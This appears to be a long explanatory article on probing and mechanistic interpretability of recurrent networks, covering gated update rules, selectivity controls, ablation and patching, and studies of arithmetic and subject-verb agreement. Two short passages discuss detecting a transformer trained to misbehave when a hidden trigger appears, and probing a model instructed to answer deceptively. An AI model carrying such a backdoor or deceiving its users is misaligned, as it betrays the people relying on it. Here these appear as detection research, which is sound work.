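# Mechanistic interpretability of recurrent networks and its relation to probing

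## Recurrent networks, probes and circuits

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time, such as a word, character, number or frame of a game, and updates an internal state as it goes. As in any neural network, its computation depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are right. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows, so it may do its task very well without its makers being able to say how.

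A recurrent network has no direct access to earlier elements of a sequence, so its state must carry any information it uses from them. Explaining the network's behaviour therefore largely means explaining what the state holds, how new input changes it, and which parts of it affect the output.

In probing, a researcher trains a small second model to predict some property of the sequence from the recurrent network's state, for instance whether a bracket is still open. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the procedure the network uses. They look for the units and connections that produce a behaviour, and usually check their answer by altering them. The two methods can give different results, because a probe can accurately predict a property that has no effect on what the network does.

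Researchers were probing recurrent networks and studying their mechanisms before the current terms for this work existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts Jeffrey Elman among the field's forerunners. In 1991 he followed the hidden states of a recurrent network along their main directions of variation as it processed a sentence. In the 1990s C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and others grouped such states into a finite set and described the network as an automaton that moves between them by fixed rules. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues found single units that tracked quotation marks and line length, and many probing studies followed from 2016. Interest then shifted to the transformer, an architecture that reads all earlier positions directly instead of compressing them into a state, and most current methods were developed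 for it. The survey still lists how to trace a cause through a series of state updates as an open question.

### Four update rules

In general form a recurrent network computes

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, coded as a list of numbers, and $h_t$ is the hidden state, the vector of activations that the network carries from one step to the next. Each entry of that vector is the activation of one unit. The function $F$ is the same at every step, and an output layer turns $h_t$ into a prediction.

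Elman's simple recurrent network makes the plainest choice of $F$:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The matrix $W$ weights the input, $U$ weights the previous state, and $b$ adds a constant offset to each unit. The entries of $U$ are the recurrent weights. The entry in row $i$, column $j$ sets how strongly unit $j$ at one step affects unit $i$ at the next. The function $\tanh$ maps each result into the range between −1 and 1.

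Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, mention a proof that even the simplest recurrent networks are Turing complete, meaning they can in principle carry out any computation. But such constructions need unrealistically precise numbers, and we can infer little from them about what training will find. A practical weakness of the update rule is that it overwrites every unit at every step. To keep a value for fifty steps, the network must pass it through $U$ and $\tanh$ fifty times without corrupting it.

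Gates are the usual remedy. A gate is a value between 0 and 1, computed afresh at each step, that sets how much of the state the network keeps, overwrites or passes on. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has two of them:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$u_t = \sigma(W_u x_t + U_u h_{t-1} + b_u)$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b)$$
$$h_t = u_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - u_t) \odot \tilde h_t$$

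Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reset gate $r_t$ decides how much of the old state enters the candidate $\tilde h_t$. The update gate $u_t$ then mixes old state and candidate. A unit whose update gate sits near 1 keeps its value, and if both gates are near 0 throughout, the new state depends on the current input alone. (Most papers write the update gate as $z_t$. The letter $u$ leaves $z$ free for the quantity that a probe predicts.)

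The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is older than the GRU and has more parts. Beside $h_t$ it carries a second vector, the cell state $c_t$. In the form now standard:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$
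$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

In an LSTM, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $\tilde c_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state appears in $h_t$. A cell keeps its value unchanged for as long as its forget gate is 1 and its input gate is 0. If its output gate is also near 0, almost none of that value appears in $h_t$, so anyone who probes an LSTM needs to say whether they probed the cell state or $h_t$.

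State-space models drop the squashing function from the update altogether:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The coefficient $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ how strongly the current input enters, and $C_t$ which parts of the state go into the output $y_t$. In earlier models of this family the coefficients are constants. In a selective state-space model, of which Mamba by Albert Gu and Tri Dao is the best known, they depend on the current input, so the network can store one word and ignore the next. The update remains linear in the previous state. In Mamba $A_t$ is also diagonal, so each entry of the state shrinks by its own factor and the entries do not mix. The gates of the GRU and the LSTM depend on $h_{t-1}$, whereas a Mamba layer computes its coefficients only from its input, so its own state does not affect what it keeps. A Mamba language model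 stacks many such layers, so the input to a higher layer may already contain information about earlier words from the layers below.

### What a probe measures

A probe is an auxiliary model that predicts a property from a frozen network's activations. The researcher stops training the network, runs it on many sequences, and stores each state $h_t$ together with $z_t$, the value that the property has at that step. Then comes the search for a function $g$ that makes the total error

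$$\sum_t L\big(g(h_t), z_t\big)$$

as small as possible, where $L$ penalises wrong predictions. Only $g$ changes. A linear probe has the form $g(h) = Vh + c$, with one more function on top that turns the result into probabilities if $z_t$ is a category. Fresh sequences then show how well the probe does.

In a recurrent network, a probe's target can have a different value at every step. Hupkes and colleagues used this to test hypotheses about how a network evaluates arithmetic. They wrote down the intermediate results that a given method of calculation would produce and checked whether a probe could predict them from the network's state at each step. They called the probe a diagnostic classifier and kept it linear so that it would read information out of the state rather than compute the answer.

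Their reading of high accuracy, that the network computes the information, is reasonable at first but needs a baseline, because a flexible enough probe can score high even when the activations carry little information about the property. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that many early probing methods, because they weren't carefully designed, seemed to extract more from random word vectors than from trained ones. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. They called the difference selectivity. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones has shown mainly that it can memorise. A property is therefore decodable if a probe predicts it from the activations better than a suitable baseline does.

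Even a probe's clear success can be hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that the probe may detect a correlate of the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech, and that a state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Failure is just as hard to interpret, because the information may be missing or stored in a form that this type of probe cannot read.

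### Ablation, patching and the weights

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, claimed to carry out a given computation. Researchers have three main tools for finding circuits and testing these claims, and two of them change the network while it runs.

Ablation removes a unit, channel or connection, for example by setting it to zero, and measures what happens to the behaviour. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those recorded in a run on another input. One formula covers both. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, take it from the statistics of cause and effect, where it bears the name indirect effect. Let $m$ be a measure of the output, $x$ the input and $a$ the component under test, with value $a_1$ in the ordinary run and a substitute value $a_2$:

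$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid a = a_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_2))$$

The word "do" means that the experimenter forces the value. This is ablation if $a_2$ is zero or an average over many inputs, and patching if it comes from a run on a different input, though Barez and colleagues call all of these activation patching. Setting a unit to zero may put the network into a state it never reaches on its own, and the damage may then be due more to the unusual state than to the unit's role. A value from a real run is usually safer, and it allows a more specific prediction, that the output should move towards the answer for the other input.

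Information is causally used if changing its representation changes the output in the way the hypothesis predicts. If the output doesn't change, the information may still be used, because a network that stores the same fact twice may work without either one of the copies. In their survey, Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if the behaviour degrades without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the experimenter overwrites everything outside the circuit with activations from a run on an altered input. Small circuits that meet both tests are rare, and the survey's authors estimate that a typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

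The third tool is to read the weights and work out what they do, without running any experiment. Mueller and colleagues note that David Rumelhart and colleagues did this in 1986, in the paper that popularized the standard training algorithm. They inspected every weight of a small network and compared the rule it had learned with the one a person would use. This stopped being routine as networks grew, but researchers still do it when a network is small or when a probe or an ablation has already narrowed the search to a few connections.

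### The same weights at every step

Running a recurrent network on ten inputs means applying $F$ ten times. Unrolling the network means drawing one copy of it for each step, with arrows from each copy to the next, so that the loop becomes a chain. The chain resembles an ordinary ten-layer network, except that all ten layers have identical weights.

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of a graph without loops, which for a recurrent network has to mean the unrolled graph. Unit 7 at step 3 and unit 7 at step 4 are then separate nodes, and a circuit runs across time steps. One can also describe the circuit once, in the weights, as a set of connections that act at every step. This description is compact and applies to sequences of any length, while the unrolled one can show that a connection matters at step 4 but has no effect at step 5, because a gate has closed in between.

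Unrolling also shows what an intervention does. A change made at one step travels through all later ones. For a small change $\delta_s$ to the state at step $s$, the effect at a later step $t$ is approximately

$$\delta_t \approx J_t J_{t-1} \cdots J_{s+1}\, \delta_s$$

where $J_t$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$. In the simple recurrent network $J_t$ equals $U$ with each row $i$ multiplied by $1 - h_{t,i}^2$, so a unit close to its limits of −1 or 1 passes hardly any change along. If the product of Jacobians shrinks, the network forgets the disturbance. A network that has to hold a value needs at least one direction in which the product stays close to 1, and some analyses look for it around fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged while the input is constant.

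For a single state-space layer with given coefficients there is nothing approximate about this. The Jacobian is $A_t$ itself, and the part of the output $y_t$ that stems from the input at step $s$ is exactly $C_t A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} B_s x_s$. (Change the input, of course, and the coefficients change with it.)

The description "we ablated unit 7" is incomplete because zeroing a unit at one step, zeroing it at every step, and cutting one of its connections are different interventions that can have different results.

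### A network that keeps a sum and a count

Take a network with two units and no squashing function. One unit holds the running sum of the inputs, the other counts the steps:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad n_t = n_{t-1} + 1, \qquad y_t = s_t$$

Both units start at zero, and the output depends only on the first, which holds the sum. In the notation of the simple recurrent network, each unit has a connection of weight 1 to itself and none to the other. The input feeds the first unit, and the second has an offset of 1. The inputs 3, −1, 4 give the states (3, 1), (2, 2) and (6, 3), and the final output is 6.

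A linear probe for the count is perfect on every sequence, since it only has to copy the second entry, and a probe for the sum is perfect too. The two scores alone give no reason to treat the two quantities differently.

Setting the count to zero after the last step leaves the output at 6. Setting it to zero after the second step instead gives a final state of (6, 1), so the count is wrong from then on but the output is still 6. Setting the sum to zero after the second step gives a final state of (4, 3) and an output of 4. Patching gives more precise evidence. A second run, on the inputs 5, 0, 4, has the state (5, 2) after two steps. Copying its sum into the first run at that point, in place of a 2, makes the first run end at 5 + 4 = 9, as it should if that unit holds the running sum.

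The sum unit's self-connection, which has weight 1, carries the sum from one step to the next. This connection is part of the circuit, but no probe reveals it, because a probe reads individual states and the connection relates each state to the next. With the weight lowered to 0.5, the sum unit takes the values 3, 0.5 and 4.25. With the weight at zero, the network just repeats its latest input. The weights also explain why the count makes no difference. No connection leads from the count to the sum or to the output, so changing the count cannot affect either one, for any sequence of any length. The ablations had supported this conclusion for only one sequence.

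Trained networks are seldom this tidy. Suppose the two units instead hold $s + n$ and $s - n$, and the output is half their total. The network behaves identically, and linear probes still read both $s$ and $n$ perfectly, but the last state is now (9, 3). Setting the second unit to zero changes the output from 6 to 4.5. This looks like damage to something important, but the unit carries a mixture of $s$ and $n$, and the loss comes from its $s$ component.

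The remedy is to remove a direction instead of a unit. If $w$ is the direction along which a probe reads the count, here (1, −1), one subtracts the component of the state that lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

This turns (9, 3) into (6, 6), and the output is 6 again. Yanai Elazar and colleagues named the procedure amnesic probing in 2021. The intervention tests whether the network depends on the direction the probe found.

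### Whether probing is mechanistic

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability," and whether probing counts depends on the meaning. The narrow technical sense covers work that explains a network through its causal mechanisms, which excludes probing by itself. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals, whether activations or weights, and so includes probing. Of the two cultural senses, one covers any work from the community that calls itself mechanistic, so whether a probe counts could depend on who trained it. The other covers all of AI interpretability.

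They trace the confusion to the term's history. Chris Olah coined it for his work on image classifiers, which in 2020 aimed to understand neurons "in terms of their weights". He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to a decision. When the community around him turned to language models, other researchers had already been probing recurrent networks and ablating their neurons for years. The line between mechanistic and other work soon made little sense. In his popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the study he credited with the technique.

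Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, adopt a definition close to the narrow technical sense. They require an analysis to examine the model's internals and to establish causes by intervention. Probing alone fails the second condition, and they explicitly exclude it. A probe qualifies once researchers use its direction to change the network's behaviour, as in amnesic probing. Mueller and colleagues also class probing as correlational, and would reserve "mechanism" for a causal chain from input to output.

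The two-unit network supports the causal condition, since even a perfect probe for the count doesn't show how the network arrives at 6. But taken literally, the condition also excludes reading weights, which was Olah's original programme and involves no intervention. That seems too strict, because in a network small enough to read, the weights are the causal structure, and one can deduce from them what every ablation would do. (Mueller and colleagues call the Rumelhart paper arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study.) The case for insisting on experiments is practical, since nobody can deduce the effects of ablations from the weights when a network has thousands of units and gates that open and close.

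Some uses of a probe do not require evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for suggesting hypotheses and for detection. Their example is a linear detector that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built from the activations of a transformer trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. The detector ranked triggered inputs above harmless ones more than 99% of the time. Such a detector can work even if the direction it monitors plays no part in producing the behaviour.

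## A network that evaluates arithmetic: testing hypotheses with probes

The two-unit network above keeps a running sum because its weights were set by hand to do so. Hupkes and colleagues instead trained networks on sums with nested brackets and then tried to find out how the networks computed them.

The expressions use the whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus, minus and brackets. Each operation has its own pair of brackets, so (10 − (5 + 3)) can be read only one way, and its value is 2. An expression with nine numbers is 33 symbols long. The network reads one symbol at a time, and a linear output layer turns its last state into a number.

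Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 GRUs, each with 15 hidden units, on random expressions containing one, two, four, five or seven numbers, with 3,000 expressions of each length. They tested the networks on every length up to nine, including those missing from training. Three of the simple networks learned nothing about the bracket structure, and it is unclear how much of it the other 17 learned. Most of the GRUs did well, and their error grew slowly with length. The researchers concentrated their analysis on the best of them.

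### Two ways to do the sum

A recursive strategy treats each bracket as a small sum of its own. At an opening bracket it sets aside the result so far, together with the operator in front of the bracket, and starts again from zero. At the closing bracket it takes both back and combines them with the new result. This requires a stack for results and another for operators. (A stack is a list from which the last item added comes out first.)

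A cumulative strategy adds or subtracts each number as it arrives, so it keeps a running total and has no earlier results to store. It must still track whether to add or subtract the next number, a variable that Hupkes and colleagues call the mode. A minus sign flips the mode and a plus sign leaves it unchanged. A closing bracket restores the mode that applied when the bracket opened, so this strategy also needs a stack, but only for modes.

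On the expression (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) the two strategies go as follows:

| Symbol | Recursive: current result | Recursive: results on the stack | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | + |
| − | 5 | 0 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | − |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | − |
| − | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | + |
| 3 | −1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | + |
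| ) | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | − |
| + | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | − |
| 7 | 6 | 0, 5 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | 0 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | (empty) | −1 | + |

After the 3, the recursive strategy holds −1, the value of (2 − 3), and the 5 is on the stack. The cumulative strategy holds 6, which is 5 − 2 + 3. Both finish at −1, so we cannot tell from the network's answers which strategy it follows, but we might be able to tell from its intermediate states.

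### Plotting single units

Hupkes and colleagues first plotted each unit's activation as the GRU read an expression, the same method Karpathy and colleagues had used to find their quotation-mark units. Some plots looked promising. The first and twelfth units both changed sharply whenever the mode switched from plus to minus. The tenth might have been tracking the scope of a minus sign. The last unit seemed to respond to minus signs in the input, but also to other things.

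It was hard to learn more from these plots. The first and twelfth units look alike in them but affect the answer quite differently, because the output layer gives the first a negative weight and the twelfth a weight near zero. A correlation seen in three expressions may not hold across thousands, and nobody can check that many plots by eye. The method also finds only quantities that have their own unit. If the running total is spread over six units, each of which also encodes something else, no single plot will show it.

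They also counted how often each gate was nearly closed (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9). Some update gates were open much of the time, so their units were acting as memory. Several reset gates were mostly closed, which keeps the old state out of the new candidate value. These counts indicate how long a unit keeps its value, but not what the value represents.

### What the probes found

A probe can read all 15 units at once. Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes to predict three sequences from the GRU's states: the recursive strategy's current result, the cumulative strategy's running total, and the mode.

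The probes predicted the running total much better than the recursive result. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, predictions of the running total had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, compared with 0.52 for the recursive result. The probe for the mode was right 98–100% of the time on expressions with up to five numbers, and 93% of the time on those with nine. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU follows something close to the cumulative strategy.

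The probe's prediction does not match the true running total exactly. The true total jumps at each number and stays constant at operators and brackets, but the prediction drifts at every symbol. The network may be incorporating each number over several steps.

Right-branching expressions, in which each new bracket opens on the right, as in (5 − (2 − (3 + 7))), showed a larger discrepancy. The cumulative probes did badly on these but very well on left-branching ones, such as (((5 − 2) − 3) + 7). If the network used a stack of modes, we would expect the reverse, because all the closing brackets in a right-branching expression come at the end, when there are no numbers left to add, so the stack is never needed.

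One possible explanation is that the GRU has no proper stack. In a fully left-branching expression, every bracket opens before the first number, while the mode is still plus. A network that went back to adding at every closing bracket would get all of these expressions right. In a right-branching expression, the network must flip the mode at each minus sign and remember the result, which the GRU may do poorly. Hupkes and colleagues leave the question open.

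### From accuracy to computation

The study assumes that high probe accuracy shows the network computes the quantity, and that low accuracy suggests the quantity is missing from the state.

The way the network was built guarantees some of the probes' high accuracy. Training adjusted the output layer until a linear function of the last state gave the answer. Both strategies also hold this answer after the last symbol, so at that step a linear probe for either strategy should do about as well as the network. The GRU's answers are much worse on right-branching expressions, which may partly explain why the probes fail there.

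The most informative evidence therefore comes from the middle of an expression, where the network gives no answer and training does not directly require any linear function of the state to equal the running total. Even there, the difference between 0.95 and 0.52 is less clear-cut than it looks. On a fully left-branching expression, the two strategies hold the same result at every step, so a good fit is not evidence for one over the other. On other expressions their results still coincide some of the time, so part of the 0.52 for the recursive result could come from a state that contains only the running total. Hupkes and colleagues also report no probes of an untrained GRU, so we don't know how much of the 0.95 is due to training.

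The comparison also depends on the probes being linear. After the 3 in the worked example, a network following the recursive strategy would have −1 as its current result and would have stored 5 and a minus sign. A flexible probe could do the subtraction itself and output a running total of 6, even though the network never computed it.

The inference from low accuracy is weaker. Hupkes and colleagues justify the linear probe on the grounds that the hidden layer feeds straight into a linear output layer. This is a good argument for the answer, but it doesn't carry over to an intermediate result stored on a stack, which the network would retrieve later through its gates and squashing function. The network could store that result in a form that no linear probe can read, as a network trained to copy sequences does. The low score is therefore evidence against a recursive strategy whose results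 are linearly readable, but it doesn't rule out other recursive strategies.

There is a better argument for the mode. A gate applies the logistic function to a weighted sum of the state and the input, so for a given input it has the same form as a linear probe for a two-valued property. If the probe can decode the mode, a single gate could do so at the next step. The study does not analyse the recurrent weights, so it does not show whether any gate does this.

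### Control tasks

A linear probe for one number on a 15-unit state has only 16 adjustable values, far too few to memorise thousands of expressions. The recursive target is also a rough control, since the same kind of probe did much worse on it. Probes on larger networks have many more weights, so they can memorise more. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much of a probe's success came from the probe itself, using ELMo, a language model made of LSTM layers that read each sentence in both directions. ELMo represents each word with 1,024 numbers, so even a linear probe for 45 parts of speech has about 46,000 weights.

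Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it keeps in every sentence. "Run" might always count as an adjective. ELMo has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. For the first LSTM layer, Hewitt and Liang obtained these results:

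| Probe | Real parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learns the random labels almost as well. It also often mistakes "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." for a plural name, which the linear probe does much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe picked up separate cues for "plural" and "name" and combined them itself. If so, the probe computed part of what was credited to ELMo.

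A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on ELMo's basic word vectors after they had passed through LSTM layers with random weights, almost as high as the 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the trained one, so the similar accuracies don't show that training added almost nothing. Word identity is harder to recover from the trained layer, so a probe that does equally well there presumably relies on something else. A recurrent network with random weights passes on much of its input, which alone can make many properties decodable.

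Linear probes may miss some information, however. When the task was to find the word on which another word depends grammatically, the simplest probe scored 89.0% and one with a hidden layer scored 92.3%. The larger probe scored even higher on the random version, 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. Yet with some settings chosen for selectivity, probes with a hidden layer were still more accurate than the simplest probe, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that ELMo holds some information about sentence structure that the simplest probe cannot extract.

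### Counting the effort

Selectivity depends heavily on the probe's size and training, so the researcher has to search for good settings. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of reaching it. In their setup, two people both have the network's states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with probability one half takes one bit, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015.

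The receiver needs the probe as well, and its cost has to count. One method sends the probe's weights explicitly. The other, which they call the online code, sends the labels in growing blocks. The first 0.1% go without any prediction. Both people then train the same probe on those labels and use it for the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the data run out. With $K$ possible labels, and a probe $\theta_i$ trained on the first $n_i$ examples, the total length is

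$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(z_{n_i+1:n_{i+1}} \mid h_{n_i+1:n_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $S$ is the number of blocks. A probe that needs most of the data before it predicts well will have paid heavily for the early blocks.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with this measure. On the word vectors below the LSTM layers, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). The online code was shorter for the real labels, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. The gap was wider on the first LSTM layer, at 96 kilobits against 515. The codes gave consistent results across ten probe settings, while accuracy on the word vectors was misleading in eight of the ten.

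They also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above the word vectors were random. Probes for parts of speech reached 97.8% accuracy on the trained model and 95.7% on the random one, with codes of 192 and 294 kilobits. The two models therefore differ much more in description length than in accuracy. Nobody seems to have applied this measure to the arithmetic GRU, where it could show how much easier the running total is to learn from a trained state than from an untrained one.

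### The case against weak probes

All this assumes that a probe should be simple, or should pay for its complexity. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the assumption. If the aim is to measure how much information a state contains about a property, then a weak probe just gives a poor estimate. The quantity in question is the mutual information $I(z;h)$, the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the property. Any probe gives a lower bound on it:

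$$H(z) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(z \mid h)\big] \le I(z;h)$$

Here $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before observing the state. A better probe raises the left side and brings it closer to the true value, so one should use the best probe available, however complex. On this view, finding the structure is no different from learning the task, and deliberately limiting the probe is arbitrary.

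This seems right as an argument about information, but it doesn't help much with the arithmetic network. A state of fifteen real numbers could in principle preserve the whole expression. The best possible probe would then recover the running total, the recursive result and anything else one can calculate from the expression. To choose between strategies, we need to know what form the information takes. A linear probe is a reasonable choice here because the output layer and the gates also start from weighted sums of the state. It might be a bad choice for a network that uses its state differently.

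*Pareto Probing* (2020), also by Pimentel and colleagues, treats probing as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, because either is easy to game on its own. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts a language model, and it scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption behind the controls that a state cannot encode random labels. This objection has some merit, because if the state identifies the word, and each word always has the same label, the state determines the label.

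One could instead randomise the states and keep the real labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent if the randomisation is genuine, so using a control matters more than which kind is used.

### Information the task does not need

If a probe passes all of these tests, the state contains the property in an accessible form, but we still don't know whether the network needs it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues (2020) compared networks whose training task required a property, such as the tense of a sentence or whether its subject was singular or plural, with networks whose task did not. Probes did about equally well on both, even when the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, so pretrained word vectors alone don't explain the result.

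They also built artificial datasets in which they controlled how the property related to the task. The property was irrelevant to the right answer in some datasets, partly explained it in others, and completely explained it in the rest. Probing for an irrelevant property is like testing whether a sentence contains a particular letter, since the information may well be readable from the state even though the task never required it.

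An experiment on the arithmetic GRU would separate the two strategies by their effects. It would shift the state after the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) so that the probed value rises by 2. If the network uses the running total, this changes the total from 6 to 8, and the final answer should rise from −1 to 1. If it uses the recursive result, this changes the result from −1 to 1, and the final answer should fall to 5 − (1 + 7) = −3. The predictions go in opposite directions because the bracket follows a minus sign. Hupkes and colleagues did not intervene on the state, but a later study of subject-verb agreement used its probes to change an LSTM's behaviour.

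### When decodability and use come apart

Several recent experiments have measured both on the same network. They all use transformers, in which each position collects information from other positions through attention, a set of weights that determine how much it takes from each.

In the study closest to the arithmetic task, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on nested sequences with up to 40 kinds of bracket, where the model must close each bracket with its matching partner. Probes could predict the nesting depth, though not very precisely (a correlation of 0.67 in the basic model). Removing the depth direction from the activations did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the task. In the basic model, removing a two-dimensional subspace for the distance between brackets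 did not reduce accuracy either, while removing two random dimensions reduced it by about 20 percentage points on average. The models did depend on a single attention link, from a closing bracket to its partner, and blocking it reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points.

An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that the probed directions do matter. Removing them from the vectors that determine attention, instead of from the layer's activations, cut attention to the correct partner by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes read the output of the final layer, and by then attention has already retrieved the matching bracket, so removing a direction there may just be too late. The same problem exists in a recurrent network, where a quantity can matter at one step and still be present but unused at the next.

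A direction can also matter when most of the features that resemble it do not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. The study split the probe's direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of many simpler features. Removing the whole direction changed 18% of the model's answers from true to false or the reverse. Removing the 16 features best aligned with it changed only 7%, while removing 16 features that ranked high for both alignment and estimated influence on the output changed 12%. So in this case the model used the probe's direction, but the probe's weights were poor predictors of which parts mattered. The study tested mainly one model at one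 layer.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects a model's prediction. They trained a vision transformer to count up to ten squares and rectangles in an image. The model represents each patch of the image separately and has an extra summary position for its prediction. In the last layers, probes could read the total from a patch containing an object more than 90% of the time, but replacing that patch's activations didn't change the prediction. The count could also be read from the summary position by the middle layers, but replacing the activations there had no effect until the end, perhaps because attention was still writing new information to that position.

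The opposite mismatch appeared in the middle layers, at the image patches containing objects. Probes recovered the count poorly from the activations at these patches, but those activations strongly affected the model's prediction. Huang and Chang took one patch's activations from an image with two objects and copied them into the same patch of an image whose only object was in that patch. The model's prediction changed from 1 to 2.

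With only a probe, they would have dismissed those patches. But the patches may not have carried a count. When the source image had three objects and the target had one, copying the shared object's activations raised the prediction to 2 but never to 3. The signal seems to increase the count without specifying the total, which would explain why a probe for the exact total found so little. The experiments cover 20 pairs of images and one trained model, so how often this happens elsewhere is unknown.

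## Subject-verb agreement in an LSTM: probes, ablation and gates

Dieuwke Hupkes, who led the arithmetic study, also took part in two studies that did intervene on a recurrent network's state. Both examined an English language model that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia text and released in 2018. The model has two LSTM layers of 650 units each, predicts the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000, and received no special training in grammar. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) mainly uses probes, while *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) mainly uses ablation and analysis of the weights.

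In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject. The sentence "The boys near the car greet the guy" needs "greet" because "boys" is plural, even though the nearest noun before the verb, "car", is singular. A noun like "car", which comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor. To test the network, researchers give it the words up to "car" and compare the probabilities of "greet" and "greets". A network that followed the most recent noun would choose "greets".

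### Probing ten parts of the network

At every word, Giulianelli and colleagues recorded five vectors in each layer: the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates. For each of these ten they trained a probe to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural, using 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. They then tested the probes separately on sentences where the network preferred the right verb form and sentences where it preferred the wrong one. These are the average accuracies over all words, where guessing would give 0.50:

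| | Hidden state | Cell state | Forget gate | Input gate | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, verb right | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| First layer, verb wrong | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Second layer, verb right | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Second layer, verb wrong | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Probes predict grammatical number most accurately from the second layer's hidden and cell states. Probes on the gates are nearly as accurate, but their results are hard to interpret. Each gate depends on the previous hidden state, so information about number will tend to reach the gates whether or not it has any effect there.

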